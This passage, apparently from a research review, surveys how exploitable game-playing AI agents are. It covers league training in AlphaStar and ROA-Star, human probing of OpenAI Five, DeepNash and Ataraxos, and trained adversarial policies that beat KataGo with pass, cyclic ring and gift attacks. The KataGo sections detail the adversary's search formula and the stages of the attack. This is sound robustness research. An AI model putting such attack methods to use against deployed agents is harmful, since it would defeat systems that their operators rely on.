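Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Protoss against Protoss on one map. They too found that the exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They suspected that an exploiter searching freely had too many strategies to explore in the time available. In their own program, ROA-Star, they usually gave each exploiter a specific strategy to work on until its next restart.

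They took these strategies from a set of 193 that they had extracted from human games. Each specified the first 20 buildings and units and some of what should follow. At each restart, an exploiter received one of three settings:

- Half the time, it received a strategy that the main agent had trouble carrying out, on the assumption that the league had not explored it properly. It started from the imitation agent.
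- In 30% of cases, it received one of the main agent's most successful strategies and started as a copy of the main agent. It could then spend all its time refining the details of how to control its units.
- In the remaining 20%, it searched freely, as AlphaStar's exploiters had.

An agent assigned a strategy does not necessarily learn it. AlphaStar's main agents had earned rewards for building roughly the right things, and Huang and colleagues found that an agent could collect much of this reward by making the common units and skipping the crucial ones. In their tests of six uncommon strategies, an exploiter trained with AlphaStar's reward never learned to make the last item in any of them. They instead rewarded correct items only up to the first mistake, and added a training signal that pushed the agent toward the item it had missed. The exploiter then made the last item correctly in 50%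 to 80% of the games where it had made all the earlier items correctly.

ROA-Star also predicted what its opponent was building and earned rewards for scouting. To compare it with AlphaStar, Huang and colleagues trained both leagues for ten days on the same hardware. They then had each league's latest main agent play 100 games against every agent stored by either league.

| | AlphaStar (rebuilt) | ROA-Star |
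|---|---|---|
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Main agent's lowest win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance against the other league | 21.6% | 78.4% |

The rebuilt AlphaStar agent won 70% of its games on average, but this average didn't reveal that one opponent beat it about 99 times in 100. Because both players were Protoss, an equilibrium strategy would have been guaranteed to win at least half of its games on average. The agent fell about 49 percentage points short of that guarantee, out of a possible 50.

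ROA-Star's 44% is much harder to interpret and might be due to chance. The result of 100 games between evenly matched agents has a standard error of five percentage points, and 44% was the lowest of many results. It also shows only that no agent in the two leagues could beat ROA-Star by a wide margin, and nobody had trained a new attacker specifically against that version.

The comparison tested a rebuilt agent, not DeepMind's own program. In ten days of training, that agent took about a twentieth as many steps as AlphaStar's main agents had. Its weakness shows that AlphaStar's method can leave flaws in an agent when computing power is limited, though longer training might have removed this one.

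Shorter runs helped separate the effects of ROA-Star's two improvements. Assigning strategies to the exploiters at random made the main agent more robust, and choosing them by ROA-Star's method helped more. In another test, the researchers trained opponents to follow particular strategies. Against an opponent that relied on Stalkers, an AlphaStar-style agent won 22% of its games, while an agent that also predicted its opponent's plans and scouted won 52%.

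Huang and colleagues also asked three professional players to look for weaknesses in the final version of ROA-Star, which had trained for 50 days. Each played 20 games and could watch replays between games. ROA-Star won 12 games against one player and 10 against each of the others. It started well, but its win rate fell as the players learned how it played and tried other strategies. No player found a reliable way to beat it before the series ended, but 20 games is a very short search compared with an exploiter's.

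### Attacking a league-trained agent after training

Researchers have since used AlphaStar's league design in smaller games. *Strategy Masking* (2025) used a simplified version for the card game Coup, storing a copy of the learning agent every 50,000 games and training a new exploiter from scratch for another 50,000. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark based on fighting games, includes a league with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen.

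In smaller games, it is also practical to freeze an agent after training and then train a new attacker against it for as long as needed. The AlphaStar paper doesn't report such a test.

*Learning to Contest* (2026) measured how much a best response could take from agents that share a limited resource. Training against a growing pool of learned exploiters protected agents better than training against a single fixed adversary that always claimed the resource. Agents scored between 1.20 and 1.51 after training against the pool and between 1.90 and 2.24 after training against the fixed adversary, where lower is better and an unprotected group scores 6.

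League training gave less encouraging results in a fighting game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze agents from several training methods and used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a new exploiter against each until the exploiter stopped improving. League training made agents more robust than some of the other methods, but the exploiter still won 94% of its games against the league-trained agent. Exploiters beat the agents from every method more than half the time, so none of the agents was close to an equilibrium. Human players also found simple tactics that beat the agents fairly consistently, such as staying on the defensive and landing well-timed low kicks.

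## Programs judged by results against people

Several well-known game programs earned their reputations by beating people. A human opponent is also an attacker, but if both sides start with equal chances, a person shows that the program is exploitable only by winning more than half the time. When people lose most of their games, we still don't know whether the program is exploitable, as with LBR's losses to DeepStack.

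Tests against people are most informative when the opponents are trying to find a weakness and have time to exploit it. The tests of AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and two Stratego programs differed widely in how far they met these conditions.

### AlphaStar's exhibition matches

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar played five games each against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map, although TLO normally plays Zerg. Vinyals and colleagues note that this version could see the map without moving a camera and had looser limits on how often it could act than the later version.

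Neither player had much chance to exploit a weakness he found. DeepMind drew the agents without replacement from an equilibrium mixture of the league, so he would probably face a different agent in the next game. MaNa said afterward that he had realised how much his own play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

MaNa then won one exhibition game against a prototype that had to move the camera as people do. Neither DeepMind's announcement nor the later paper explains how he won. The prototype had trained for only seven days, so its loss proves little about the agents that had beaten him.

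The loss raises doubts about DeepMind's internal ratings, which put the camera version above 7,000 on the game's official scale, almost as high as the version that needed no camera. In 2019 a Protoss agent with 44 days of training reached a rating of only 6,275 in games against people. The two figures are not directly comparable, because that agent played under tighter limits, on more maps and against all three races.

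### The anonymous ladder test

The 2019 test took place on Battle.net, the game's official server, where the matchmaking system chose the opponents and maps. The human players had agreed to take part in the experiment, but AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, so they did not know when they were facing it.

AlphaStar's three final agents played 30 games each and reached ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. These ratings placed them above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. TLO had a rating of 6,334 when the same method was applied to his 200 most recent games.

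Vinyals and colleagues tried to keep AlphaStar's agents anonymous. In an earlier round, the anonymity broke down after 50 games, so they stopped testing although the agent's rating was still rising. They spread the final games over several accounts. These precautions gave a fairer estimate of AlphaStar's strength against ordinary opponents, but they also prevented anyone from studying it and planning against it. The researchers acknowledge that the conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

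A rating from so few games would also miss a rare but serious weakness. Under the game's rating model, a player rated *r* beats one rated *s* with a probability of about

Φ((*r* − *s*)/568),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose an agent wins half its games against equally rated opponents, except that one opponent in 30 knows a strategy that always beats it. Its win rate drops from 50% to 48.3%, which lowers its rating by about 24 points. But a rating based on 30 such games has a standard error of about 130 points, so the drop would be undetectable.

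### Where the cannon rush claim comes from

In a footnote to the ROA-Star paper, Huang and colleagues claim that AlphaStar was fragile against uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, citing games it lost to Grandmaster players in the replays DeepMind released. In a second footnote, they say that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively and so did not know what its opponent was preparing. Their evidence therefore comes from the ladder test rather than a new experiment.

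Anyone can check the replays, and Huang and colleagues also made a video of a cannon rush beating AlphaStar. But the footnotes do not give the number of such games or the version of AlphaStar that lost them. The released replays cover all the games AlphaStar played online, including those played by weaker versions from earlier in training.

Huang and colleagues' comparison lists 11 wins and 3 losses for AlphaStar against amateurs in Protoss against Protoss, the matchup in which they describe the cannon rush. They do not say where these games came from. If the games are the final agent's ladder games, the claim about that agent rests on at most three losses. Readers would also need to know how often AlphaStar defeated a cannon rush, since a strategy that wins all three attempts is much more worrying than one that wins three in ten.

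The explanation is plausible because DeepMind reported that cannon rushes were popular early in the 2018 league and that the agents later abandoned them, so later agents may have had less practice against them. Huang and colleagues' rebuilt AlphaStar also lost almost every game to one opponent. But the replays show only that AlphaStar lost some games this way. The opponents did not know whom they were playing and could not arrange a rematch, so nobody learned whether the cannon rush would have worked reliably. DeepMind released only replays, pseudocode and details of the network's design, so outsiders cannot repeat the attack on the same agent.

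### OpenAI Five and the public arena

OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach with its programs for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The first program played a simplified version with one character, called a hero, on each side instead of one per player on full teams. In 2017, OpenAI set it up at The International, the game's main tournament, where people played more than 1,000 games against it and tried to beat it by any means possible.

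Players found three kinds of exploit in the bot, which one professional had called unbeatable. In one, a player could attract the bot's creeps (computer-controlled soldiers that march toward the enemy's base) just as they appeared, and repeat this until dozens were chasing the player's hero. In a separate game, a player named Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight and survived by using healing items, including a magic wand. The bot was usually good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never met an opponent who bought a magic wand so early.

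The later program, OpenAI Five, controlled a full team, and in April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning champions of The International, 2–0. OG tried to exploit the program's weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, but the team had little time to find any in two games.

OpenAI then let anyone play OpenAI Five from 18 to 21 April. It said it had known that clever strategies could exploit its one-on-one bot, but it did not know how exploitable OpenAI Five was and wanted the public to help it find out. Before the public games began, Irpan (2019) joked in a heading that, with enough teams playing, somebody would have to win eventually.

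OpenAI Five won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4% (Engadget, *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days*, 2019). People had abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, according to Packt Hub. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%. The first human victory took 459 games, according to GamesBeat. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won it in a 45-minute game described by ONE Esports.

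The victories were concentrated in a few teams. One team won ten games, nearly a quarter of the total, and three others each won three in a row. If every team had had the same 0.6% chance in each game, the chance of any particular run of three wins would have been about one in five million. The overall win rate is therefore a poor guide to what the best opponents could do. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one victory won 24% of their games.

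A few teams beat the program more than once in the arena, but their win counts don't show whether they had found a reliable exploit or were simply very good at the game. Finding out would require comparing their winning games and seeing whether other teams could succeed with the same plan.

The arena also used a restricted version of the game, with a pool of 17 heroes. According to Irpan, an earlier version of the program chose its team by estimating the win rate of every possible combination of heroes and picking the next hero that left the opponent the least to exploit. With 17 heroes there are 9,801,792 combinations, few enough to check them all. This protected the program against the opponent's strongest choice of heroes, but only as far as its estimates were right, and it did not protect against unusual play once the game began.

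### DeepNash and the claim of an approximate equilibrium

Stratego is a two-player board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights, so good players bluff and vary their arrangements. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program that plays without search.

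The program's training method was designed to avoid the cycles that ordinary self-play can produce. The program plays itself in a modified game that penalizes it for departing from a reference strategy and rewards it when its opponent departs from one. These changes make the learning settle on a strategy, which becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In small games, where the calculation can be exact, the sequence of strategies provably approaches a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

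Perolat and colleagues say that DeepNash converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than ε by changing strategy, and is therefore robust against opponents who try to exploit it. The degree of robustness depends on the size of ε, because any strategy qualifies if ε is large enough. They do not measure ε, and they explain that training a program to minimise its exploitability would require estimating a best response throughout training, which they call computationally intractable in Stratego.

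That is a good reason not to use exploitability as a training target, but researchers could still freeze the finished program and train one attacker against it. Two of DeepNash's developers, Timbers and Lockhart, had helped develop ABR to do this.

DeepNash's main evaluation was against people on Gravon, an online games platform, over two weeks in April 2022. It won 42 of 50 ranked games and placed third in both the yearly and the all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs, none of which had been built to beat it. It lost a few games to one of them, Celsius1.1, mostly after Celsius1.1 gambled by capturing pieces early with a high-ranking piece. Perolat and colleagues point out that even a perfect equilibrium strategy might lose some games to such a gamble.

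The most direct search for weaknesses took place during development. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, worked with the team from June 2021, looking for weaknesses in successive versions that the team then tried to fix. The paper gives no count of what he found, but it describes one weakness that a patient opponent could exploit. The network gave every legal move, even a terrible one, some chance of being played, so an opponent could keep making harmless waiting moves until DeepNash blundered. To prevent this, the developers removed moves with very low probabilities and added rules to catch the remaining obvious mistakes.

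DeepNash later did worse against stronger players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that it won 19 games and lost 9 in a demonstration at the 2023 Stratego World Championship, and lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. The paper also argues that the Gravon test was weak because most strong players had left the site, and the final 2022 ranking listed only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents on Gravon did not know that they were playing a program or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for exploits or to try the same trick twice.

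Sokota and colleagues had a stake in the comparison because they had built a rival program, Ataraxos. They asked DeepMind for a match between Ataraxos and DeepNash, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

### Ataraxos and a paid search for weaknesses

Sokota and colleagues designed their own test to avoid these problems. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. The researchers told him the program would not adapt to his play, and they chose a long series partly to give him a chance to find and exploit its weaknesses. The games took place over three weeks so he could prepare between them. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

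Niemeijer won one game against Ataraxos, drew four and lost 15, a score of 15% if a draw counts as half a win. De Boer thought that playing an opponent who could adapt was a large handicap for the program. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

Ataraxos's result against Niemeijer is much better evidence than the Gravon results that a top player can't easily find a winning plan. Sokota and colleagues calculate that, if the games had been independent, a program no more likely to win than to lose would have done this well in fewer than one in 3,800 series. The calculation applies only to Ataraxos's strength against Niemeijer, and a different opponent might have a strategy he never tried.

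Games against existing bots would not have shown how different the two programs were. The table gives the percentage of games each program won against five bots that both teams used.

| Bot | DeepNash (800 games) | Ataraxos (100 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Asmodeus | 99.7% | 99% |
| Celsius | 98.2% | 98% |
| Celsius1.1 | 97.9% | 97% |
| PeternLewis | 99.9% | 98% |
| Vixen | 100.0% | 99% |

DeepNash did slightly better than Ataraxos against every bot, but Niemeijer beat DeepNash in the 2023 demonstration and won only one game in 20 against Ataraxos. Sokota and colleagues consider these bots useful only as a sanity check. They also warn that Elo ratings are unreliable in Stratego, partly because good players randomise so much that the differences between them look smaller than they are.

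Some of the developers' other experiments suggest where an attacker might look. The training included a term that kept the program's play varied, and when the developers weakened it too quickly, the play became predictable and often easy to exploit. The finished program also searches before each move, guessing the opponent's hidden pieces by assuming that the opponent plays as it does. Those guesses might be unreliable against an opponent who arranges and moves pieces in ways that Ataraxos never would. The developers anticipated this and trained the guessing network with a technique meant to help it in unfamiliar positions, but only an attacker looking for such positions could test how well this works.

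They also built a version for Barrage Stratego, which uses eight pieces a side, and tested it in four series of 50 games. Without search, it beat the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. Niemeijer, ranked first, came closest with 21 wins, 26 losses and 3 draws, a score of 45%. A score from 50 games has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so he might have been the program's equal or slightly better. His score fell to 33% in another 50 games against the version with search, although he already knew something about that version because it arranged its pieces in the same way.

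Ataraxos is at least open to further testing, because the researchers have published their code and training the program cost less than $8,000. A group with modest resources could train a copy, freeze it and train an attacker against it.

### What each test could have found

These human opponents learned about the programs mainly by playing them. By contrast, LBR had access to the complete strategies of the programs it played, and AlphaStar's exploiters could play thousands of games at once. The table compares the tests against people, including ROA-Star's series against three professionals.

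| Test | Games | Could opponents knowingly reuse a winning idea? | Reward for winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar exhibitions | 5 per player | Hardly, because the agents changed | Not reported |
| AlphaStar ladder test | 30 per final agent | No | Ordinary rating points |
| ROA-Star series | 20 per player | Yes, with replays to study | Extra pay for two of the three players |
| OpenAI Five arena | 7,257 in total | Yes, for about three days | Place on a public leaderboard |
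| DeepNash on Gravon | 50 in total | No | Ordinary rating points |
| Ataraxos against Niemeijer | 20 | Yes, over three weeks | $100 per win, $50 per draw |

ROA-Star's opponents could choose to be paid either a flat 100 yuan a game or 150 for a win and 50 for a loss. They played in two sessions a week apart. The player who chose the flat fee won two fewer games than each of the two who chose to be paid by results. Huang and colleagues also paid herO, the second-ranked Protoss professional, $100 for each best-of-three match he won. He lost the first match 2–0 and won the second 2–1. That would fit with him having learned something, but five games are far too few to tell.

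Even a motivated expert can try only a few ideas in 20 games. If one idea in a hundred would beat a program and the player tried a new one every game, the player would have only an 18% chance of trying a winning idea during the series. Even then, the winning idea would be hard to recognise, because the result of a Stratego game depends partly on luck.

The arena had far more games, but thousands ended when people gave up, and most teams could not have carried out a difficult plan even if they had thought of one. A better human test would combine the arena's many games with Niemeijer's conditions, so that skilled people could share what worked and earn money by repeating it.

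A longer series against one person is also practical. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested their program for a real-time strategy game on a public ladder for two months, and it ranked first every week. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A series of 256 games gives an opponent many more chances to find a weakness than Niemeijer had, but the opponent's 67 wins still put no positive lower bound on the program's exploitability.

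People can draw on ideas from outside the program's training, which gives them an advantage over exploiters trained by self-play methods. The players who led creeps around the map found a situation the Dota bot had not learned to handle in about a thousand games, far fewer than a learning program would normally play. People can also carry out an attack that a machine has found, as they later did against Go programs.

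## Trained attackers against superhuman Go programs

An attacker that trains against a frozen program has a fixed target, unlike AlphaStar's exploiters, whose opponents kept changing, and it can play far more games than a person can. Researchers trained such attackers against simulated robots and later against Go programs. The Go attackers beat superhuman programs despite playing at a beginner's level.

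### Simulated robots

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked agents that control simulated humanoid robots in two-player contests. In one, a runner wins by crossing a finish line and a blocker wins by stopping the runner. Another group had trained these agents by self-play against older versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker for 20 million steps with the PPO learning algorithm. This was less than 3% of the runner's training and took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker could see what the runner did but nothing inside the runner's network.

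The new blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, yet the runner fell over without touching it. This blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the blocker trained by self-play. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1%, so unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough to confuse the runner.

To test whether the blocker's posture caused the falls, the researchers always showed the runner a typical starting position instead of the blocker's actual position. The runner then won 99% of its games against the adversary, but it lost 78% against the ordinary blocker, which was worse than before. Being able to see the blocker usually helped the runner, but it also gave the adversary a way to make it fall.

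The attack worked better in some contests than in others. In humanoid sumo wrestling, where a player who falls loses, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the adversary did worse than opponents from self-play. The adversary performed poorly when the wrestlers were four-legged robots, whose joints gave it fewer positions to manipulate.

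Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner. The new adversary won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying in the way and tripping the runner. All these agents were far below human ability, so more capable programs might still have been safe from such attacks.

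### ABR against a copy of AlphaZero

AlphaZero is DeepMind's self-play program for chess, Go and shogi. Timbers and colleagues trained their own copies for chess and Go, then attacked them with ABR, a learned attacker they had also tried in poker. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the published Go results, ABR won 90% of games when the copy chose moves without search and 65% when it searched 800 positions per move. Nobody had tested this copy against people, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength by comparing it with other programs. Their estimates of its strength with search ranged from about the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly superhuman.

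In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them, and remove those stones before counting. Most computer rules skip this step and count every stone still on the board.

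ABR won by exploiting a scoring method that did not remove dead stones. In the example Timbers and colleagues describe, it kept playing until the board was almost full, then both players passed and ABR won on the count. Human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded the game to AlphaZero.

AlphaZero's network had predicted a win until the end. It gave passing such a low probability that the search hardly examined it, and when the search did, the network rated the result as a certain win. In one case, more search reduced the estimated value to 0.23, on a scale where 1 is a win, but by then the search had visited the pass so many times that the program chose it. The researchers' best guess is that such boards appeared only at the beginning of the network's training, and that it later lost what it had learned about scoring them.

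In chess, ABR beat a version of the program that had trained on 50,000 batches of positions, but it failed against every version that had trained on 100,000 or more. These failures are weak evidence of robustness, because ABR, which started from a random network, found no way to win even though better players than the program clearly existed. The full program could beat Stockfish, a leading chess engine, at level 5 but not at any higher level.

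### How the attack on KataGo worked

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo then searches ahead, and the number of visits is how many positions it examines before each move. The researchers estimated that the network alone played at the level of a weak professional, and that KataGo was superhuman with more than 128 visits.

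The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. While training and playing, it could run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but it could not see the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has the same access. LBR had similar access to the poker bots, except that the output of KataGo's network is not the move KataGo chooses after searching.

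KataGo learned by playing itself and studying both sides' moves. The adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from positions on its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

The adversary also searched differently. A self-play program assumes while searching that its opponent would choose moves as it does. When the adversary's search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it drew the move from the probabilities given by KataGo's network. On its own turns it followed the move *c* with the highest value of

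*V*(*c*) + α · *P*(*c*) · √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*(*c*)).

Here *V*(*c*) is the average estimated value of the positions examined after *c*, and *P*(*c*) is the probability the adversary's own network assigns to *c*. *N* counts the positions examined from the current one onward, *n*(*c*) counts those from *c* onward, and α is a constant. Both counts leave out unfinished positions where KataGo is to move. The first term favours moves with high average values so far, and the second favours moves with high *P*(*c*) that the search has hardly tried.

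This search treats KataGo as if it never looked ahead, so it underestimates KataGo when KataGo does look ahead. Wang and colleagues also built a more accurate version that runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns. That multiplied the compute needed by KataGo's number of visits, so they trained with the first version, using 600 visits per move.

An untrained network would lose almost every game to KataGo and, like ABR in chess, might never learn how to win. The researchers therefore first trained the adversary against older, weaker versions of KataGo, which its developers had published. Once the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to the latest version with increasing amounts of search. Under KataGo's training method, a network also learns to predict details such as who will own each point on the board, so the adversary could learn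 something even from games it lost.

### The pass attack

The researchers trained their first adversary only against versions of KataGo that did not search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the latest of these versions. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary secured a corner of the board and scattered stones through the area that KataGo controlled. Those stones were dead by human standards, but they stopped KataGo from scoring that area while they stayed on the board. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won the count. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, its network predicted that it would win by 135 points on average, even though one pass by the adversary would make it lose by 86.

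This weakness was easy to find, but a little search was enough to protect against it. An untrained attacker that played random moves along the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. The trained adversary won only 15% of its games when KataGo searched with eight visits, and none when it used 32.

Some people objected that KataGo had done nothing wrong. By human convention, the adversary's stray stones would come off the board and KataGo would win easily, so perhaps it passed because it had learned, or its users had configured it, to follow that convention. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off all the options that make KataGo behave this way. KataGo's network also receives the scoring rules as an input, and it had trained under the rules used in these games at least as often as under any other set.

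The reply is enough to make these wins a valid lower bound on KataGo's exploitability under those rules, but not to make them important to someone who plays KataGo under human rules. The same is true of ABR's wins in Go. The objection does not apply to the researchers' second attack, which captures stones in the ordinary way.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues stopped the pass attack by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The researchers trained a new adversary against this defended KataGo in 28 stages, starting with a small early network and ending with the latest network at 131,072 visits. The table shows the new adversary's results against the latest network.

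| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Defended | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Undefended | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Undefended | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Undefended | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

If the players split the colours evenly, an equilibrium program could be sure of winning half its games, but the undefended KataGo with 4,096 visits won only about 3%. The attacker's win rate against KataGo with 10 million visits has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but even the low end is above half. With that much search, KataGo needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

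The results against the undefended KataGo are important because the ban on passing had created a weakness of its own. Sometimes whichever player moves in part of the board loses stones there. The right choice is to pass, but the defended KataGo had to move. Another adversary learned to set up such positions and consistently beat the defended version but lost to the original, while the cyclic adversary beat both.

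Training the adversary took about 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It played less than 2% as many games as KataGo had, but games against an opponent that searches deeply take a lot of computing. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The attack has several stages:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks dead.
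2. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's own stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. KataGo fails to rescue the ring, and the adversary captures it.

In a game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began the inner group on move 20 and started to surround KataGo's ring around move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere, and the loss of the ring decided the game. In such games, KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and the prediction often collapses only one move before the capture.

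David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that its network misjudges groups that form closed loops, which rarely appear in normal games. The network was convolutional, so it combined information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu proposed that the network had learned a local method of deciding whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings.

Wang and colleagues compared positions in which changing a single stone broke the ring but left the same groups safe and the same next moves best. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently. Inside the network, the clearest difference was in a few channels (sets of units that cover the whole board) in layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the activity of the same channels. These channels are evidently involved in the error, although it may begin in an earlier layer.

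More search helps only if it looks far enough ahead to correct the network's estimates. The researchers took ten positions from games in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. With further training, however, the adversary learned to set traps that took more moves to complete. When the fully trained adversary beat KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

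### Beginners, experts and other programs

The adversary plays badly against everyone else. A member of the team who was new to Go beat it as both Black and White. The researchers also put it on KGS, an online Go server, for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice's level. Its search modelled human opponents as KataGo, which may have lost it some games, but the researchers doubt that a more accurate model would have helped much.

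The results are therefore non-transitive, since a beginner can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. (How often strong players form such cycles is a matter of dispute.)

The adversary also won a few games against two programs that it had never trained against and that even the best human players almost never beat. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, although its search was still predicting KataGo's moves.

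People used the same attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and repeated the attack without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits as well. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

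KataGo had been public since 2019 and had many enthusiasts and professionals among its users, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness before. A strong player who knew about the weakness could use it to win almost every time, so years of games against people had been a poor test for it. Finding the attack took thousands of days of computing and access to the network's outputs, but repeating it required neither.

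### The cost of an attack as a measure

A more basic objection, which Timbers and colleagues raised about chess, is that exploitability cannot distinguish a strong but beatable program from one that always resigns. The same objection applies to any Go program that always plays the same way, because an opponent who has beaten it once with each colour can repeat those games. Wang and colleagues accept that KataGo was bound to have weaknesses, since perfect play in Go is out of reach, but they did not know how hard those weaknesses would be to find.

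*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines a program's robustness at level *p* as the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins at least a fraction 1 − *p* of its games against the program, while using no more computation per move than the program does. Nobody can calculate this exactly, because it would mean trying every possible training method. Each successful attack gives an upper limit, so a better method can only lower the estimate.

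Someone could win half their games against a Go program by spending as much computing as its developers did to train an equally good one. An attack is therefore informative if it wins more than half its games with much less computing than the victim's training took. An early version of the cyclic adversary won 65% of its games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits after using 4.7% as much computing as KataGo's training. Unlike exploitability, the computing needed for an attack distinguishes KataGo from a program that resigns on its first move, which would lose to an untrained adversary.

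The percentages are rough because they depend on estimates of the compute used to train the victim. Wang and colleagues reported that the fully trained cyclic adversary used 14% as much compute as KataGo's training, but Tseng and colleagues put the same adversary at 10%. The figures differ because Wang and colleagues used a minimum of 15,881 V100 days for KataGo's training, while Tseng and colleagues estimated 21,681. The percentages also don't measure how easy an attack is to repeat after it is published.

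Tseng and colleagues also call a program human-robust if it never loses a game that an ordinarily skilled person could reliably have saved by taking over at the right moment. This test doesn't depend on the amount of computing used. KataGo fails it against the cyclic attack, because an amateur could save the game by capturing the small group inside the ring.

### KataGo's repairs

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. He had spent several hours preparing these positions by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100 days, after which it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

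Tseng and colleagues used the same method against newer versions of KataGo and against two defences of their own. The table shows the results. It gives each adversary's training compute as a percentage of the victim's, including the compute used to train any earlier adversary it started from.

| Defended program | Attack | Training cost | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
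| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Last adversary in the series | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Last adversary in the series | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
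| Nine rounds of retraining | New cyclic attack | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo makes a pointless move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid this because it would recreate an earlier position, so a dead group of the adversary's stones comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason. A person would avoid this by not offering the stones.

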